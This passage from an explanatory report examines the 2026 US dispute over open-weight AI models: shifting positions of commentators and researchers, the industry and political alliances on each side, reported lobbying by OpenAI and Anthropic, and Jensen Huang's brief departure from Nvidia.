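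Ball also admitted that the job had changed his public writing. He said that nobody at OpenAI censored him, but that his posts were now "a form of commercial speech, whether I like it or not". He planned to post less because hostile replies had made X useless for testing ideas. A new job can lead someone to say less in public even if their opinions stay the same.

### Was he right about the economics?

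Stout (2026) gives the best reply to Ball in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Private companies and volunteers can provide such goods, as they do with open-source software, so the state doesn't have to take over just because something is a public good. Stout also thinks Ball's argument is inconsistent. If frontier models stay much better than free ones, customers will keep paying for them and investment will continue. If customers switch, they have decided that the difference isn't worth the price.

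That reply rebuts the "communism" label but doesn't address the worry that nobody would pay to train the next model. Like Brookings, Stout points to Linux, which companies support because it helps them sell other things. Lambert had doubted in the March interview that this could work for frontier AI, because nobody had ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make in order to sell more of something else. Today's open models cost far less, so his objection applies mainly to future models.

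Ball's claim that every advocate of open weights he had met eventually accepted state provision is also hard to believe of the whole field. Ball used "public good" to mean a state service he feared, while Amodei used it ten days later to mean a free product he welcomed.

### Nathan Lambert

Lambert trained open models called Olmo at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In the March interview, he was sure that the gap between open and closed models would widen because closed developers had more computing power, data and talent. He said his own work was "totally falling behind the frontier".

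By July he had changed his forecast. He wrote that K3 had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from the six to nine people had been debating. He agreed with Ball that open models slow investment at the frontier by reducing closed developers' profits and valuations. But he thought this was good for society because it would spread AI through the economy, leave less power with a few companies and give everyone more time to deal with new capabilities. He still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies.

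Lambert now also values the lag between closed and open models as a protection. He thought publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would do relatively minor harm, though few security specialists would be comfortable with that judgement. But he expected much stronger models, and wanted the best ones to appear in a controlled, closed form several months before open equivalents. He thought an open model that was alone at the frontier would carry serious risks.

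He had also left the Allen Institute by then. If his job had been the reason he supported open models, his support might have weakened after he left, but it did not. Leaving may have made it easier to voice reservations, although he had already said in March that people who cared only about open source were not thinking things through. New evidence best explains his changed forecast, because he named K3 and explained which estimate it had altered. It is also a reasonable explanation for his caution, since Ball, from the opposite side of the industry, expressed a similar worry about future open models.

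### Bengio, Hinton and Musk

Yoshua Bengio is the clearest example of someone whose change of position cannot be explained by a job or a company's interests. His laboratory in Montreal created Theano, an early open-source tool for building neural networks, and he supported open science throughout his career. In early 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, he concluded that human-level AI might arrive much sooner than he had believed. In a July 2024 essay answering critics of AI safety, he still saw benefits in open-source AI but warned that publishing the weights of much more capable systems could be dangerous. He did not want companies alone to decide whether to publish them.

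Bengio kept his university post throughout and had no closed model to sell. He explained which evidence had changed his mind and when. His new view of openness could still be wrong, because it depends on a forecast about later models. ChatGPT showed how quickly AI was improving but gave no direct evidence about the effects of publishing weights.

Hinton's case is less clear because his employment did change. He left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. He has since compared publishing the weights of large models to letting people buy nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Leaving Google removed a reason for silence, but by his own account he was already alarmed, because recent language models had persuaded him that digital systems might soon learn and share knowledge better than people. He made no strong earlier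 statement in favour of open weights, so we can date his public warnings better than any change in his view of openness.

Elon Musk's statements are harder to explain. When Sutskever told him in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open over time, Musk replied "Yup". He later left OpenAI, founded a competitor and sued OpenAI, partly for abandoning its original openness. In July 2026 he gave the letter on open weights his "full support" (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). All four explanations fit, because models had changed, his commercial interests had changed, he had a new company, and the letter concerned restrictions on open weights in general rather than OpenAI's research policy. A one-word email and a short post are too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

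### When people answer different questions

Much of the apparent agreement in July 2026 arose because the question had changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter reprinted Ball's follow-up, is the clearest example. He headed a section of his analysis of K3 with the claim that open-weight models are unsafe and nothing can fix this. He put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%. Yet when news broke that the administration might ban Chinese open models, he was "absolutely not in favor" of a ban, although he would consider keeping the models out of critical infrastructure.

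| Person | Should developers publish the most capable weights? | Should the US ban Chinese open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Only if tests show the model is safe enough | No |
| Ball | Probably not for much longer | Does not advocate it |
| Lambert | Yes, but some months after closed models reach that level | No |
| Mowshowitz | Considers it unsafe | No |

These four people's answers to the first question still differ almost as much as before, although the last column alone would suggest that they had all come to support open weights. Companies' positions can be misread in the same way. OpenAI's signature commits it to opposing early restrictions on open models, but it could keep every future flagship model closed without breaking that commitment.

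Mowshowitz accused many prominent supporters of open weights of holding a position that no capability, however dangerous, would change. That is unfair to Lambert, who describes the kind of model he would not want to see published first. It is fair to ask anyone else in the debate what would change their mind, because people who name a condition now can much more easily show later that they were moved by evidence and not by a new job or product.

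## Alliances, interests and the politics of AI risk

In 2026, groups with very different goals for AI policy took the same positions on some issues. Chip makers, startups and academic researchers all opposed limits on open models. Anthropic and many of Washington's China hawks wanted fewer advanced chips to reach China, although Axios notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over military uses of Claude.

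### What each group gains

| Group | What it wanted in 2026 | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia | No early restrictions on open models | Many more customers than a few large AI developers |
| Cloud hosts, such as Microsoft | No early restrictions on open models | Sales of computing to people who run those models |
| Startups, such as Replit | Continued access to Chinese models | Lower prices and models they can customise |
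| Closed developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Action against distillation and national rules for powerful models | Less competition from cheap models |
| Safety researchers | Tests before powerful releases | Influence and funding, if governments act on their warnings |
| China hawks, such as Garbarino and Moolenaar | Chinese models out of government systems | Less dependence on China |
| Free-market officials and advisers, such as David Sacks | Few new rules for AI companies | Faster growth, for which they can take credit |

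Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, but it has a particular reason to want open models to succeed. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. Companies that run open models could eventually become Nvidia's main customers. But Nvidia has also backed a more secretive company, investing $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in late July.

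Some companies have interests on both sides. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in closed developers, but they also rent out the servers that customers use to run open models. Both tried to stay out of the dispute before they signed the July letter. A ban on Chinese models would protect OpenAI from cheap competitors, but it would also strengthen the government's power to decide which models a company may offer. OpenAI had just had to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Forlini suggests it may fear more intervention.

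### Unlikely allies

People who wanted limits on AI models disagreed about which models to limit. The investor Bill Gurley therefore oversimplified the dispute when he described it as a fight between people who want OpenAI and Anthropic to control everything and people who don't.

Safety researchers and China hawks agree only about restricting models that are both Chinese and dangerous. If an American company wanted to publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, many safety researchers would want to stop it, but a China hawk might welcome it as an alternative to Kimi. On 20 November, Garbarino and Moolenaar urged the administration to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, but they also wanted American open-weight developers to get more computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate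 to forefront*. A small Qwen model that sorts restaurant reviews may worry a China hawk but not someone whose main fear is biological weapons.

Nvidia and the House chairmen both want strong American open models, but Nvidia and many China hawks disagree about selling chips to China. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic wants such sales to stop, so it is closer than Nvidia to the hawks on chips, but Nvidia is closer to them on American open models.

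Nvidia's public message also resembled Xi Jinping's. Fortune (2026) observed that Xi was making the same case for openness and against restrictions as the July letter, and that this was awkward for the letter's American signatories. But agreeing about openness doesn't make them allies, because the letter calls for the United States to lead in open models, while Xi wants China's models and institutions to gain influence.

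Anthropic had used one of the open-weight camp's arguments in June, when the government's order forced it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, supported the company in an open letter, complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* accuses Anthropic of using this argument to defend its own product but ignoring it when other people's models were under threat. The comparison is fair as far as defenders are concerned, but Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still monitor and withdraw, which is different from publishing a model's weights. The Next Web finds that distinction coherent but convenient.

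### Did OpenAI and Anthropic lobby for limits?

Two days before the July letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the companies as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter, and Anthropic denied that it had ever sought a ban. By 26 July, the New York Times had published a less flattering account of what the two companies did in private.

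凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, says that five people familiar with the matter described how the companies had lobbied regulators about Chinese open models. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a later Times report said that both companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. PPC Land cites an Axios article of 20 July in which an unnamed source said that leading AI developers or their allies kept bringing the administration proposals for a ban.

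| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic raised concerns about Chinese open models with regulators | Five unnamed people, in the first Times report |
| OpenAI's allies quietly pushed for limits | First Times report |
| Both companies pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals | Later Times report, which cites more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials |
| Leading developers or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months | One unnamed source, in the Axios article |
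| OpenAI signed the letter against early restrictions | Public list of signatories |
| Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban | Public statement by Amodei |

Only the last two rows are confirmed, and the last is confirmed only as a record of what Amodei said. OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment. The Times has a copyright lawsuit pending against OpenAI and Microsoft, which is relevant to its coverage but no reason to reject it.

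Much of this could be true at once. Anthropic publicly wants the government to deter large-scale distillation, and sanctions on Moonshot would be one way to do that. Asking for them would be lobbying to limit a Chinese open-weight developer, but not to ban open weights. OpenAI could likewise have asked for targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, which the July letter it signed accepts. If it asked officials to restrict Chinese open models in general, however, its lobbying contradicted the letter. The published accounts don't describe OpenAI's requests precisely enough to tell.

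Lobbying disclosures might not settle this either. American companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised and which agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, but not which side they took. A filing could show that OpenAI discussed open models with the Commerce Department, but not whether it asked for a ban.

Political donations are easier to trace than to interpret. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Forlini mentions the gift but offers no evidence that it concerned open weights. On 23 July, Brockman told journalists, including Forlini, that "having more models is a good thing".

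### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle published a theory of such alliances in 1983. Many Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The two groups didn't have to like each other, or even meet, to help keep the same law in place. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

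The investor Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in 2023. He cast people worried about AI risk as the Baptists and executives who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was among the first to sign the July letter. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic made much the same accusation in 2026. Sacks said the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

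Almost any rule has both moral and commercial supporters, so finding one of each proves little. The details of the rule are more informative because the two groups want different ones. For example, Baptists who sincerely support restrictions on alcohol sales would also want the police to stop bootleggers.

The Trump administration considered sanctioning Chinese developers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. These measures would have hurt OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors but done almost nothing to stop criminals from using copies of the models they already had. A commercial motive, or a fear of dependence on China, would explain the measures much better than a fear of misuse.

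Mandatory testing is harder to explain as protectionism, because it would also bind the companies that ask for it. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that disobeyed. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. But large closed developers could afford the tests more easily than other developers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

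The open-weight side also has supporters who are motivated by principle rather than profit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Mozilla and EleutherAI, both non-profits, signed the letter alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. Its details suit the signatories that sell chips and rent out servers. The letter calls for the government to give researchers and startups more computing power, and some of the money spent on this would go to those signatories. It does not ask any signatory to publish its training data or code, which many researchers would value more than another set of weights.

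This coalition also did better politically. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed away from its harshest options and turned to making American models more competitive. It also left open-weight models out of the voluntary tests it introduced in August. The advocates of limits never had an alliance of the kind Yandle described, at least in public, because Anthropic rejected the ban that would have helped it most and the China hawks wanted more American open models. Xi's visit in September may also have contributed to the open-weight coalition's success, since industry officials expected Washington to avoid harsh measures before it.

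### Can a motive make a warning false?

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". He thought it was mostly about money and market power. He may well be right about the participants' motives, but the financial interests of the people warning about K3 don't change how well it can attack a weakly defended network.

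A motive does affect how much we should learn from a warning. The calculation is

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the model is dangerous) / P(warning if it is harmless)

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a closed developer would warn about a rival's open model 95% of the time if it were dangerous and 90% of the time if it were harmless. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 20% should raise it only to about 21% after hearing the warning. If Nvidia would give the same warning 30% of the time about a dangerous model and 5% of the time about a harmless one, its warning should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. A self-interested warning can therefore be almost no evidence of danger, but it is not a reason to think the model is safe.

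The same applies to reassurance. Nvidia's claim that open models strengthen security is weak evidence by itself, because the company would probably make it whether or not it were true. Statements against a speaker's interest are stronger evidence, such as Z.ai's admission that a release can't be reversed or Amodei's rejection of a ban that would have protected his business.

Tests by people with less at stake are better still. The joint assessment of K3 by the British and American institutes is the best evidence on that model's hacking ability, although neither institute is free of political pressure. CAISI, the American institute, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, took part in the administration's debate over restricting Chinese models. The British institute's involvement lessens this concern.

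### What people mean by safety

Groups that support opposite policies can all say that they put safety first, because they mean different things by it. The signatories of the July letter use "safety" to mean that many people can find a model's faults, that defenders have good tools and that the economy doesn't depend on a few companies. Anthropic uses it to mean testing a model for dangerous skills and alignment problems before release. Officials who talk about security often mean protection from China.

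The policies also conflict with one another. Chip controls that weaken Moonshot would also weaken a free competitor that limits OpenAI's market power. Mandatory tests might stop a dangerous release but drive out a small developer that can't afford them. If an American company published its best model, other companies would depend less on both China and OpenAI, but attackers would get the model too.

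In the summer of 2026, China got most of the attention. The dispute began with a Chinese model, and the administration's options were aimed mainly at Chinese companies. When officials retreated, they promoted American open models as the alternative. That approach reduces dependence on China and may spread power more widely, but it does nothing about the misuse of an American model. People who fear misuse therefore have reason to be wary of allying with people who mainly fear China, because they may get officials' attention without getting the tests they want.

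The public had little visible influence. Both camps mostly counted self-selected supporters, such as the companies that signed the July letter, the 1,324 people behind "Pacing the Frontier" and the founders who answered the Little Tech Association's survey. An Axios article about the association reported that Americans say large tech companies have too much power. People who hold that view might support open weights for creating competition, or mandatory tests for binding large companies.

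A useful poll would have to describe a particular rule and its drawbacks. People who agree that dangerous AI shouldn't be free to download might also agree that the government shouldn't decide what they can run on their own computers.

### Jensen Huang's eleven days away

Huang was the open-weight coalition's best-known spokesman, and he had used his first post on X, on 24 July, to promote its letter. On 12 November Nvidia announced that he had resigned with immediate effect. According to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026), he resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Trump said the attorney general had assured him that officials knew of nothing illegal Huang had done and saw no danger to national security in his return.

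There is little sign that the coalition weakened while Huang was away. On the day he resigned, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face wrote that "we'll keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever", according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Delangue had an interest of his own, since Nvidia had agreed to buy his company for $12.9 billion. Nvidia had also announced a $6 billion deal with the startup Poolside to support open AI in America. Huang's resignation didn't end these commitments, although a new chief executive might have made fewer.

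The scandal strengthened calls in Washington for a tougher policy on China, The Straits Times reported on 18 November. The government acted mainly on chips. It issued its rule on remote access to chips four days after Huang resigned. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company it had been investigating for over two years on suspicion of diverting chips to China. The woman in the alleged affair was a former Megaspeed executive. Officials must have been preparing the rule before the resignation, so the scandal probably affected its timing at most.

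We may learn more about the coalition from Huang's return than from his absence. According to The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement*, unnamed people said Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened because they were convinced only Huang could protect American open-weight models. The Straits Times reports this as only part of their reason. The White House did not comment on the connection, though an official said the next day that the administration had long given open-weight models "strong support".

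Trump may have had other reasons. He said publicly that Huang's return would be good for the company and the country. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* links to a video whose title cites officials' economic concerns. The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns* reports that Trump and Huang have a close personal relationship and that the board had rejected Huang's offer to return only days earlier.

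If the unnamed sources are right, the coalition's influence depended heavily on one man's access to the president, even though it had more than 270 signatories. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator similarly worried that political trouble for Huang and Nvidia could be "a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights", which would hurt small companies. The trouble continued after Huang was reinstated. Three House committees planned to interview him the following week, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised to investigate any wrongdoing by Nvidia's executives or the administration.
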